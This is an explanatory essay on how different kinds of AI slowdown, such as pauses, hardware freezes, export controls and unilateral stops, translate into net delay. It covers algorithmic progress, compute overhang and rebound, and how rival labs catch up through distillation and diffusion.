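# How the way AI is delayed determines what an extra year is worth

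## What it means to gain a year

A delay to advanced AI is the time by which an event or policy postpones the arrival of a given level of capability. The debate centres on transformative AI, meaning systems able to change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Two delays could move transformative AI to the same date and still lead to very different worlds, although researchers and officials often judge a proposal by the length of the delay, as if an extra year were a fixed quantity. In one world, governments have frozen the training of stronger models, and researchers spend the year testing existing systems. In another, new power stations are late, while every laboratory keeps improving its methods with the chips it has, trailing companies catch up, and nobody spends more on safety than before.

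Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes a related comparison over longer spans. It compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. The date matters because in the later worlds AI has had time to spread through the economy, the safety field has grown, and China is more likely to be in front.

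A year can come from four sources:

- Governments can agree on a pause. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario by a group that writes detailed forecasts, the United States and China move the creation of superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans) from 2030 to 2040.
- Chips or electricity can run short. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, works with the assumption that each further tenfold increase in a laboratory's stock of compute adds a year of lead time.
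- Export controls can hold back one country by denying it advanced chips. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, argues that democracies hold a substantial lead in compute and should avoid squandering it.
- One developer or one country can slow down alone. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends that the US government impose limits on American companies even if China does not follow.

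The question of what an extra year is worth grew out of an older dispute over whether anyone should try to slow AI at all. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who wrote for the research group AI Impacts, complained that people who feared extinction from AI had mostly dismissed the idea of slowing it without examining it. She collected the objections she had heard, and several concern the value of delay more than its feasibility. One is that a slowdown might mainly affect the United States and let people elsewhere take the lead. Another is that fast progress now might force slower progress later, so a slowdown now would leave room for faster progress afterwards. A third is that safety work might go best just before dangerous systems appear, so a year gained early would add little. Grace thought many of the objections were at least somewhat wrong. She also disliked treating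 a delay that cannot last forever as no delay at all, since such questions usually come down to finite amounts.

### Terms

The **frontier** is the most capable AI that anyone has at a given time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) puts 179 models on a single scale by combining their scores on 38 standard tests. GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 1.60, and GPT-5, among the best models when the paper was written, scores 2.65. The frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year. It isn't tied to one company, so if OpenAI stopped and Google passed it, the frontier would still advance.

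**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. On that trend, a developer that used 10²⁶ operations to train one model would use 5 × 10²⁶ to train its successor a year later.

**Algorithmic progress** is improvement in methods that gets more capability from the same compute. For example, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gpt-oss-20b took the same training compute as GPT-3, a much older model, but does substantially better on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge. The essay prefers the term "software progress" because better training data may account for much of the gain.

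**Effective compute** is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A developer with five times the training compute and algorithms five times as efficient has 25 times the effective compute. The measure fails for distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation lets a developer reach an existing level of capability with less compute, but, as Epoch AI points out, it does not let the developer go beyond that level with the same compute. A follower's rapid gains are therefore a poor guide to how fast it would improve without a stronger model to learn from.

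A **lead** is the time a follower needs, at its normal pace, to reach the capability the leader has now. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) for cyber tasks matched the scores the closed models had six to seven months earlier. If that model's developer keeps up its pace, the closed models' lead over it is about half a year.

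An **overhang** is compute or methods that exist but nobody yet uses to build more capable systems. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) gives the example of the World Wide Web, which went from an obscure standard to a household name very quickly because computers and modems were already in homes and offices. A pause on training can create a similar condition if factories keep producing chips. AI Futures Project describes the unused compute as "dry tinder" that could produce a very fast takeoff once an agreement to pause ends.

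A **rebound** is the faster progress that follows when a restriction ends and developers use the overhang. Its size depends on their choices, as a model in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, considers a laboratory whose compute doubles every six months and that normally spends half of it on research into stronger models. At full speed, the laboratory needs 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outdoes top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, research speed rises with the square root of research compute.

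Suppose the laboratory halts this research for the first twelve months, while its compute quadruples. It could then repeat its original progress exactly one year late using an eighth of its compute. If it goes back to using half, it starts at twice its original speed and, by Gan's equations, finishes in about 11.2 months instead of 18. It is then 5.2 months late, having made up 6.8 of the twelve months it lost. Gan built this scenario from the AI Futures Project's judgements, not from measurements.

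### Two formulas for net delay

Net delay is how much later a given capability arrives, once one subtracts the progress that continued and the progress that developers made up afterwards. When a restriction covers the whole field for T months:

net delay = T(1 − r) − B

Here r is the share of normal progress that continues during the restriction, and B is the time made up after it ends. The value of r ranges from 0, when progress stops, to 1, when the restriction has no effect. Gan's laboratory has T = 12 months, r = 0 and B = 6.8 months, so the net delay is 5.2 months. If it had used only an eighth of its compute, B would have been zero and the net delay would have been a full year.

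B also depends on the capability in question, because the laboratory has little time to catch up before a milestone that comes soon after the restart. In the same model, a level that the laboratory would normally reach after six months arrives 9.3 months late, while the end point arrives 5.2 months late. A claim that a policy "buys a year" is incomplete unless it specifies which capability arrives a year later.

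A different calculation applies when the leader stops alone for T months and everyone else carries on:

delay of the frontier = T − max(0, pT − L)

If a leader with a lead of L months stops for T months, a follower working at p times the normal pace makes pT months of normal progress, and the first L of those close the gap. If pT is smaller than L, the follower is still behind when the leader resumes, the frontier hasn't moved, and the delay is the full T months. Otherwise the follower has moved the frontier forward by pT − L months, which shortens the delay by that amount. A follower that keeps its normal pace (p = 1) therefore limits the delay to L months, however long the leader waits. If that follower starts three months behind, a twelve-month stop and a three-year stop both gain three months.

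Followers may not keep that pace, because part of their speed comes from the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances through its own research and through diffusion, which closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. Diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at the start and less as the gap narrows. In this model, a follower six months behind takes twelve months to catch a halted leader, averaging half a month of progress per month, so a twelve-month stop delays the frontier by the full twelve months.

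This result does not independently support AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Gan chose the model's parameters to reproduce that estimate. Unlike the model, the formula also treats p as a constant and ignores rebound. In practice, a follower that has just taken the lead has nobody left to copy, and a leader that resumes after a year will usually have far more compute than when it stopped.

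### A worked case

One example can cover every kind of delay. In it, a restriction lasts 12 months, and growth in effective compute comes half from hardware (more training compute) and half from algorithms. A rival company is 3 months behind the leader, and a rival country is 6 months behind.

The gaps are round numbers within the range of published estimates. Ho and colleagues thought several leading laboratories were probably a few months apart, and AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by roughly four to eight months.

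Suppose hardware growth stops for everyone while algorithms advance as before. Half of normal progress continues, so r is 0.5. If there is no stored compute to release at the end, B is zero, and a 12-month restriction gains 12 × (1 − 0.5) = 6 months. Gaining a full year would therefore require a two-year restriction.

The even split between compute and algorithms is an assumption that we can check against published growth rates. Effective compute is the product of compute and algorithmic efficiency, so their contributions add on a logarithmic scale. If compute grows by a factor c each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor a, the algorithms' share of progress is ln a / (ln a + ln c). Epoch AI and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment of the evidence for governments, both put c at about 5. At that rate, the split is even only if algorithmic efficiency also grows about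 fivefold a year.

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2x to 6x a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites a range from 3x to 60x. The survey in Epoch AI's essay has central estimates of 3x, 6x and 16x, mainly for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Its author's best guess for all training is 10x, with an 80 percent interval from 2x to 50x. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, Eli Lifland estimates about 6.3x for algorithms and 4.5x for compute, which makes the algorithms' share 55 percent.

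The table converts such rates into time, with compute at 5x a year, algorithms unaffected by the restriction and no rebound.

| Algorithmic efficiency, growth per year | Algorithms' share of progress | Net delay from a 12-month hardware freeze | Freeze needed to gain 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 30% | 8.4 months | 17 months |
| 3x | 41% | 7.1 months | 20 months |
| 5x | 50% | 6.0 months | 24 months |
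| 10x | 59% | 4.9 months | 29 months |
| 50x | 71% | 3.5 months | 41 months |

Most of the central estimates lie between 3x and 10x a year. Across that range, the share runs from 41 to 59 percent, and a year's freeze gains about five to seven months. The extremes deserve less trust. Epoch AI warns that the estimates rest on few models, many with undisclosed training compute, and that their combined error bars run from 1.1x to 300x a year.

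The arithmetic also treats compute growth and algorithmic progress as independent. If algorithmic progress depends on growing compute, as the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest, a hardware freeze slows algorithmic progress too, so r falls below one half and the freeze gains more than six months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes this dependence. It forecasts that if compute growth slows as OpenAI's spending projections imply, AI that can complete month-long software tasks with 50% reliability will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

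### Three questions about any delay

The algorithmic progress that continues during a restriction determines r, and it depends on the kind of restriction. A chip shortage leaves researchers free to look for better methods, while an agreement that opens laboratories to inspectors could limit that search. Methods that researchers find but cannot yet use at scale add to the overhang, so r can be low during the restriction and B large after it.

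A freeze that binds all competitors equally can leave their order roughly unchanged, whereas a leader that stops alone starts losing its lead in the first month. The length of the frontier's delay does not reflect this difference. In the worked case, a rival country closes a six-month gap during the leader's twelve-month stop. When the rival catches up, it has not yet moved the frontier, but the leader has no lead left to use for a second stop.

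The value of an extra year depends partly on how much safety research gets done during it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by Gan, separates a pause in which all compute serves customers from one in which the compute freed from capability research goes to safety research. Both delay the frontier equally, but a calibration in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* shows how much safety learning could differ between them. It assumes that half of ordinary safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and that the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute, which is normally 5 percent. If all compute serves customers, learning runs at half its normal rate. If the freed compute goes to safety research, safety's share rises to 55 percent and learning runs at about 2.2 times its normal rate, so the same twelve months yield more than four times as much safety knowledge.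 The learning curve is an assumption, since nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

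## How much algorithmic progress continues when compute is held back

The six-month net delay in the worked case assumes that algorithms keep improving at their usual speed without more compute. If they can't, the delay would be longer than six months, and a long freeze could nearly stop progress at the frontier.

Researchers short of chips can still work on algorithms by reading papers, writing code and trying changes on small models. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training methods behind two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3, and finds that nine took negligible compute to develop. Some of these do the same arithmetic faster, so no full training run is needed to check that they produce the same model.

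Researchers also need compute to learn which ideas work, because small tests can mislead them. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped OpenAI pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many methods "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Developers also need compute to benefit from some known methods, which save little in a small training run but a great deal in a large one.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

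*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorts well-known algorithmic advances by whether their benefit depends on model size. Compute-independent advances bring similar gains in small and large models, while compute-dependent ones help little, or do harm, until the model is large. The paper measures each advance by its compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs to reach a given result divided by the compute the new method needs. A gain of 2 means the new method needs half as much compute, and a gain below 1 means it needs more.

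The table lists gains estimated from published papers, then gains measured by training two small versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

| Advance | Type | Gain estimated from papers | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (the design of nearly all current language models) | Dependent | 20–50x | no test | no test |
| Mixture of experts (only part of the network works on each word) | Dependent | 7–11x | no test | no test |
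| Sparse attention (each word draws on only some earlier words) | Dependent | 4.8–7x | 0.52x | 0.96x |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory when the model runs) | Dependent | 1x | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Rotary embeddings (encode the distance between words) | Independent | 1.7x | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| Layer normalisation (keeps signals in the network at a stable size) | Independent | 1.67x | 1.84x | 1.42x |
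| FlashAttention (suits the calculation to the chip's memory) | Independent | 1x, but 2–4x faster | 1.06x | 1.00x |
| The last three together | Independent | no estimate | 3.48x | 1.80x |

Sparse attention almost doubled the compute needed to train the smaller model and made little difference on the larger one, as one would expect of a compute-dependent method. But neither model was large enough for it to help, so the large gains in the third column come from other people's results. The compute-independent gains were also smaller on the larger model. The experiment can't show whether they would keep shrinking with size, because it tested only two sizes and stopped training after 50,000 steps, when convergence would have taken about 600,000.

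Josephson (2025), a member of the team, put the compute-dependent share of historical gains at perhaps 99 percent in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* That figure is too high for calculating delays, which depend on the logarithm of effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, the estimates from papers in the table give 86 to 89 percent.

Experiments at MIT produced a similar figure. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending these curves to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, the team estimated that the move from LSTMs to early Transformers improved compute efficiency by a factor of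 352. A better rule for balancing model size against training data added a factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted added a factor of 2.6. The first two gains depend on scale and make up 88 percent of the total when measured in logarithms.

The Transformer dominates both calculations, so their agreement is weak confirmation. The MIT result also depends on extrapolating well beyond the largest experiments, by five orders of magnitude according to Epoch AI.

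Barnett's catalogue seems to point the other way. He found that researchers could have developed about half of the 36 methods with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023. The two findings are compatible, because discovering a method and benefiting from it take different amounts of compute. The Transformer came out of experiments on a single machine with eight older chips, which had about one percent of the capacity of eight H100s. A cap would not have prevented that discovery, but without larger training runs the Transformer's advantage would have stayed far below 352-fold.

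The catalogue probably understates how much compute research needs. It covers only published experiments, so it leaves out failed attempts and much of the later work that confirms a method at scale. It also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the Transformer. The compute used to develop a typical new method has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median method in 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations to develop, so a cap that would have blocked little research in 2020 would block much more by then.

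How much compute algorithmic progress needs is disputed. Tom Davidson, who studies the automation of AI research, argues that scientists can extrapolate from small experiments, and notes that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though researchers now run fewer experiments at frontier scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at the leading labs may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. Both could be right about a freeze that leaves existing chips in place, since experiments of that size would continue. They would disagree about a policy that took the chips away.

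### Answer one: algorithms advance at the old rate

The simplest assumption is that algorithmic progress depends only on time. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted such a trend to more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold improvement a year. If the trend doesn't depend on compute, the table in the first section applies unchanged.

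If algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute, how much of it continues during a delay depends on its yearly rate, and newer estimates of that rate are higher. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated it again using their single scale for 38 tests, and described their results as higher than earlier work but broadly consistent with it. Epoch AI's survey lists 6x a year from the team's main method, 10x from direct comparison of models and 20x from a simpler regression.

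The highest figures are for catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to match a capability that already exists. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett also works, tracks the smallest amount of compute anyone has used to reach each level of capability. From 2023 to 2025 that amount fell by 16x a year at the median level and by about 60x a year on a weighted average. The post's overall forecast for the following year is 20x, with an 80 percent interval from 2x to 200x.

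This is catch-up progress, meaning how quickly a capability becomes cheap after someone first reaches it. Frontier progress is how quickly better methods would improve the best models if compute stayed the same. Catch-up can be faster because followers can use distillation and already know the goal is reachable. Using 60x in the formula for a hardware freeze would therefore wrongly suggest that a year's freeze gains only 3.4 months.

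Even as a measure of catch-up, 60x a year may be too high. Estimates for different capability levels range from about 2x to about 30,000x a year, which a critic in the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* took as a sign of an unreliable method. The critic also suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were inflating the result. A rerun without them lowered the average to 44x and left the median at 16x. Another objection, that developers increasingly tune models to the tests and so make later, lower-compute models look better than they are, still stands. But even the critic's forecast for one capability level implied that the compute needed would fall 13-fold in a year, so the two sides disagreed less about catch-up than their exchange suggests.

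Two pieces of evidence favour the view that algorithmic progress does not depend on growth in compute. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 in about 2.8 million chip-hours under American export controls, whereas Meta used 30.8 million hours on better chips to train a model that performed about as well or worse. Sanderson and colleagues read this as a sign that progress would continue even if compute stopped growing, though DeepSeek's most effective methods were compute-dependent. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Some work on data, such as building practice tasks for models, takes people and money more than chips.

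The statistical weakness in these estimates is that compute grew throughout the period, so what looks like progress over time may really be the effect of more compute. The models also assume that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given date. If richer laboratories have better methods, the analysis can misjudge how much progress is due to time alone. Parker Whitfill, an economist at MIT, has argued that the true rate of algorithmic progress might be as much as nine times slower than one published estimate, and Epoch AI's essay concedes that the criticism could be devastating.

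### Answer two: a tenfold cut slows progress about sixfold

In AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, research depends partly on compute. In 2026 the project used the model to ask what happens to a company that loses nine tenths of its research compute. The cut applies equally to experiments, AI systems that do research, and the final training of new models.

The answer depends on how one counts effective compute. Suppose a company has spent 100 units of training compute with its present methods. In the year after the cut it can spend only 10 more, using methods ten times as efficient. There are three ways to do the sum:

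- Divide past compute by ten. Effective compute drops from 100 to 10 at once, as if the company had lost the model it already has. This overstates the slowdown.
- Keep past compute and apply the new methods to all of it. Effective compute rises to 110 × 10 = 1,100, as if new methods could improve training runs that ended years ago. This understates the slowdown.
- Apply the new methods only to new spending. Effective compute rises to 100 + 10 × 10 = 200.

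AI Futures Project takes the last approach and treats effective compute as a stock that a yearly flow adds to:

growth rate of E = (T × S) / E

E is accumulated effective compute, T is the training compute used per year, and S is the efficiency of current algorithms. When T falls tenfold, the growth rate of E also falls tenfold. That rate then recovers because S keeps growing faster than E, until the two grow at the same rate.

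The rate at which S can rise follows a law that economists use for research in general:

growth rate of S = research effort / S^β

Algorithms get harder to improve as they get better, and β sets how quickly the difficulty grows. A company with little compute has a lower research effort. It also needs better algorithms than a company with more compute to reach the same capability, so the improvements it needs are harder to find.

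If the cut divides research effort by m, these relations give a long-run slowdown N of

N = (m × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

The slowdown N is close to m when β is near zero and approaches the full factor of ten as β grows. AI Futures Project's interviews and surveys of AI researchers suggest that ten times the experimental compute multiplies research effort by about 2.5. If m is 2.5, the slowdown is fivefold when β is 1 and 6.3-fold when β is 2.

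In the project's simulations, which sample uncertain parameters from distributions, the median slowdown is about 6x, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5x to 8x. The slowdown depends little on how capable AI is when compute is cut. If the cut comes two years before AI automates coding, the median is about 5x. Most of the uncertainty comes from the current rate of software progress and from the survey-based link between compute and research effort, which may not hold for a tenfold change. The model also treats training as one continuous run. Real companies sometimes have to start again from scratch, which is much harder with little compute, so the true slowdown could be somewhat larger.

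The sixfold figure compares the cut with a company whose compute and staff are frozen at their old level. The cut has a larger effect when compared with normal growth. In the worked example, effective compute normally grows 25-fold a year, with hardware and algorithms each contributing a factor of five. If training compute drops tenfold and algorithms improve at 1/2.5 of their usual rate, effective compute grows only about 1.45-fold in the first year. That is 12 percent of normal progress on a log scale, so a 12-month cut with no rebound gains about 10.6 months.

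### Answer three: progress in proportion to compute

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, November 2025) links algorithmic progress most closely to compute. It forecasts the time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR defines as the length of software task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability, usually 50 percent. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months.

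The derivation starts from two assumptions. The time horizon Y depends only on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by the algorithmic multiplier A. Algorithms improve through experiments, according to the same kind of law as in AI Futures Project's model:

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

In this formula, E is the compute used for experiments, and λ sets how strongly more experiments speed up research.

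1. Let γ be the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by one percent and algorithms stay the same. Then growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A).
2. Algorithms can improve at a steady rate only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast. In the long run, therefore, growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.
3. If a laboratory divides its compute between training and experiments in stable proportions, C and E both grow at the rate of total research compute. Then growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute.
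4. Since 2019 both the horizon and research compute have grown at steady rates, so γ has been constant over that period. If it stays constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon, and stopping the one eventually stops the other.

The derivation treats experimental compute as the only limit on algorithmic research, so adding researchers, human or AI, would make no difference. That assumption rules out a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms ever faster on a fixed stock of chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker call the assumption contestable and limit their forecasts to the period before any such explosion. They also tried a version in which human labour counts, where halving compute growth while staff numbers keep rising cuts growth of the horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50.

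Their empirical test concerns step 4. If γ is constant, models that share the same algorithms but differ in training compute should fall on a straight line when the logarithm of the horizon is plotted against the logarithm of compute, and the slope should be the same for every model family. The team used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 because each family comes in several sizes trained with nearly identical methods. A single slope for all 30 data points explained 90.6 percent of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and tests. The line flattened at the top, perhaps because Meta trained its larger models on the same amount of text as its smaller ones. Correcting for this raised the figure to 94.9 percent.

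The fit is good across about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it covers only two families, and many of the horizons are estimates from other tests. It supports the claim that more compute lengthens the horizon when algorithms stay fixed, which even someone who thinks algorithmic progress is independent of compute can accept. The theory assumes the part that matters for a delay, that algorithmic progress slows when experiments do, so the fit doesn't test it.

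The team's forecasts use OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028. Month-long tasks arrive four years later than the old trend implies at 50 percent reliability, and about seven years later at 80 percent. Delays are longer for longer tasks and higher reliability because AI reaches them later, so more of the remaining progress falls in the period of slow growth. If the flattening at the top of the line is real, delays lengthen further, and week-long tasks at 50 percent reliability arrive seven years late instead of two.

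Algorithmic progress is proportional to compute growth only in the long run, and a one-year freeze is too short for this to hold. When experimental compute stops growing, algorithms at first improve as fast as before, then slow down as ideas get harder to find. The table applies the team's research law to the worked case, with λ equal to β so that algorithms normally improve as fast as compute grows. The table again assumes no rebound.

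| Assumption about algorithms | Net delay from a 12-month freeze | Net delay from a 24-month freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of compute | 6.0 months | 12.0 months |
| Research law, β = 0.4 | 7.4 months | 16.3 months |
| Research law, β = 1 | 8.4 months | 18.6 months |
| Long-run proportionality from the first day | 12.0 months | 24.0 months |

For a single year, the research law adds roughly 1.5 to 2.5 months to the independent case. The difference grows with time because each further month comes when algorithmic progress is already slow.

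In AI Futures Project's model, the effect of freezing compute depends on when the freeze starts. With one researcher's settings, stopping all growth in compute at the start of 2027 postpones the automation of coding from 2030 to 2039, so the remaining progress takes four times as long. Stopping growth at the start of 2029 postpones it only to March 2031, a little over two years after the freeze begins instead of a little over one. The earlier freeze slows progress more because it removes more years of growth in experiments, which would have offset the growing difficulty of research.

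### Evidence that would decide between them

The record since 2019 cannot distinguish between these answers, because compute grew steadily throughout. The most informative case would be a frontier laboratory whose research compute stopped growing while its staff stayed the same. If algorithmic progress is independent of compute, it would continue unchanged. Under the research law, it would fade over a year or two, and the speed of the fade could be used to estimate β. A sudden tenfold cut in compute would be a sharper test, since AI Futures Project's model implies that progress would immediately drop tenfold and then partly recover.

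Anyone looking for such a case has to measure total research compute, not just the size of the largest training run, because training may take only a small share of the total. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume a tenth in one of their checks. Progress during a year of flat training runs, such as the one Epoch AI describes, therefore doesn't refute proportionality if spending on experiments was still rising. The laboratory would also have to be at the frontier, because a follower short of chips can advance by copying.

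AI companies could measure λ directly by giving comparable research teams different compute budgets and comparing their results. AI Futures Project now relies on researchers' opinions to estimate it. Barnett proposes interviews to learn how much compute goes into failed experiments for each one that reaches a paper. Epoch AI would like someone to repeat the comparison of old and new methods at a larger scale. If the Transformer's advantage stopped growing well below the scale of today's training runs, the 88 percent figure would fall and independence would look more plausible.

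The largest gap in the evidence is post-training, the stage that turns a pre-trained model into a useful assistant or reasoner. The MIT experiments include no methods after 2023, and Barnett's catalogue omits post-training. Yet on some tests, post-training improved early reasoning models about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have. Nobody outside the labs has enough data to say how fast these methods improve or how much compute it takes to find them.

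Automated research could change how much algorithmic progress continues during a delay. In AI Futures Project's model, additional coding labour can multiply research effort by at most 15 when compute is fixed, whereas Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume it has no effect. A laboratory could test this by adding AI researchers without adding chips and measuring whether its algorithms improve faster. If they do, the lower rows of the table overstate what a freeze would gain once AI does much of the research.

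## How capabilities spread and rivals catch up

A developer behind the frontier can improve without discovering anything itself, because it can learn from whoever is ahead. If most of its progress comes this way, it will slow down when the leader does, but if its progress comes from its own research, it will catch up with a leader that has stopped and then overtake it.

In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, called this kind of learning "drafting", a term from cycling. A rider close behind another meets less wind and needs far less effort to keep pace. Chinese laboratories similarly save effort by staying a few months behind American ones.

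### How a follower gains on a leader

Distillation needs only access to a stronger model, and it saves the most where the leader's costs are highest. According to the Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American developers now spend more than half their compute on reinforcement learning (RL) and related techniques. In RL, a model tries solutions to a task and learns from what succeeds. A follower can skip much of that search by training on the leader's finished answers. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its strongest one, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent.

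Anthropic says that five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, points out that such counts are the provider's allegations, and nobody has independently verified them. SCSP also says that the Chinese developer MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude release within a day, which suggests that distillers value new models.

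Copying another model's answers takes a follower only part of the way. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho argues that a model needs large-scale trial and error of its own to reason well across many kinds of task, so a follower still has to do the reinforcement learning itself. Small models also retain less of what they copy. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5 percent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while a distilled version with 32 billion parameters scored 62 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored 34 percent.

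A follower can continue training an open-weight model directly, without first collecting its answers as training data. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that once one Chinese laboratory has distilled an American model and published the result, others can distil from it freely. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers, in turn, now build products on Chinese open models.

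Followers also copy methods that others have shown to work. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, working from limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories released their own within months, some using several times less training compute. Copying still takes time, because the follower must learn which details matter and then run its own training. Epoch AI observes that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use more compute for experiments than for final training runs.

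Frontier laboratories pay a premium for the newest datasets and RL environments (practice tasks on which a model can train), but vendors often sell the same material more widely months later, at much lower prices. In a ChinaTalk hypothetical about two identical laboratories, the one that waits pays a tenth of the price, gets the same training result, and can spend the savings on something else. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at GovAI, says Chinese laboratories buy specialised training data and describes China's own industry for it as very young.

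Hiring and published papers help both sides. Of 100 Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, and Qian estimates that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do. American laboratories also read the papers in which DeepSeek explains its efficient designs. Theft more clearly favours the follower, and only theft can give it a model the leader has never released.

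A leader can cut off some of these channels by ceasing to improve and others by keeping its models private.

| Channel | If the leader stops improving | If the leader improves but releases nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Continues up to the level of the last released model | Continues up to the level of the last released model |
| Open-weight models | Existing files remain usable, and better ones come only from other developers | Existing files remain usable, and better ones come only from other developers |
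| Proven methods | Fades as the follower works through what is already known | Slows, because rumours and hires must replace the public example |
| Cheaper data and environments | Fades once the follower has bought the existing stock | Continues, since vendors sell whether or not the leader releases |
| Hiring | Transfers existing knowledge only | Continues, and each hire is worth more |
| Published papers | Continue as long as researchers publish | Continue, except for the leader's own |
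| Theft | Yields nothing beyond the last model | Continues, and reaches unreleased models |

### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the strongest open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. They counted an open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of resampled versions of the test data. This rule favours open-weight models, and the lag grew to six months when the researchers instead required the open-weight model to score higher. An earlier Epoch AI study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a lag of three months.

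Open-weight models probably lag the leading closed models by more than public tests suggest. They do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and the leading closed laboratories do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison of public and private tests, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may come from outside companies hosting the open-weight models badly.

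Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. ChinaTalk puts the current gap at six to seven months, and adds two more to account for models that American companies use internally before releasing them. After the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The latest in U.S.-China AI competition* put the gap at six to eight months and described China as increasingly reliant on American technology to stay that close.

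The UK's AI Security Institute found a narrower gap, but it measured only cyber capabilities. NDTV reported in July 2026 that, according to the institute, leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI measured a cyber gap of six to seven months, at the upper end of the institute's latest range, so the narrowing may not have lasted.

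As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, all of these figures measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. A decision to stop depends on the lead, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The two are equal only if the follower moves as fast as the leader did. Both also jump with every major release, so a difference of a month or two between measurements means little.

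### China without drafting

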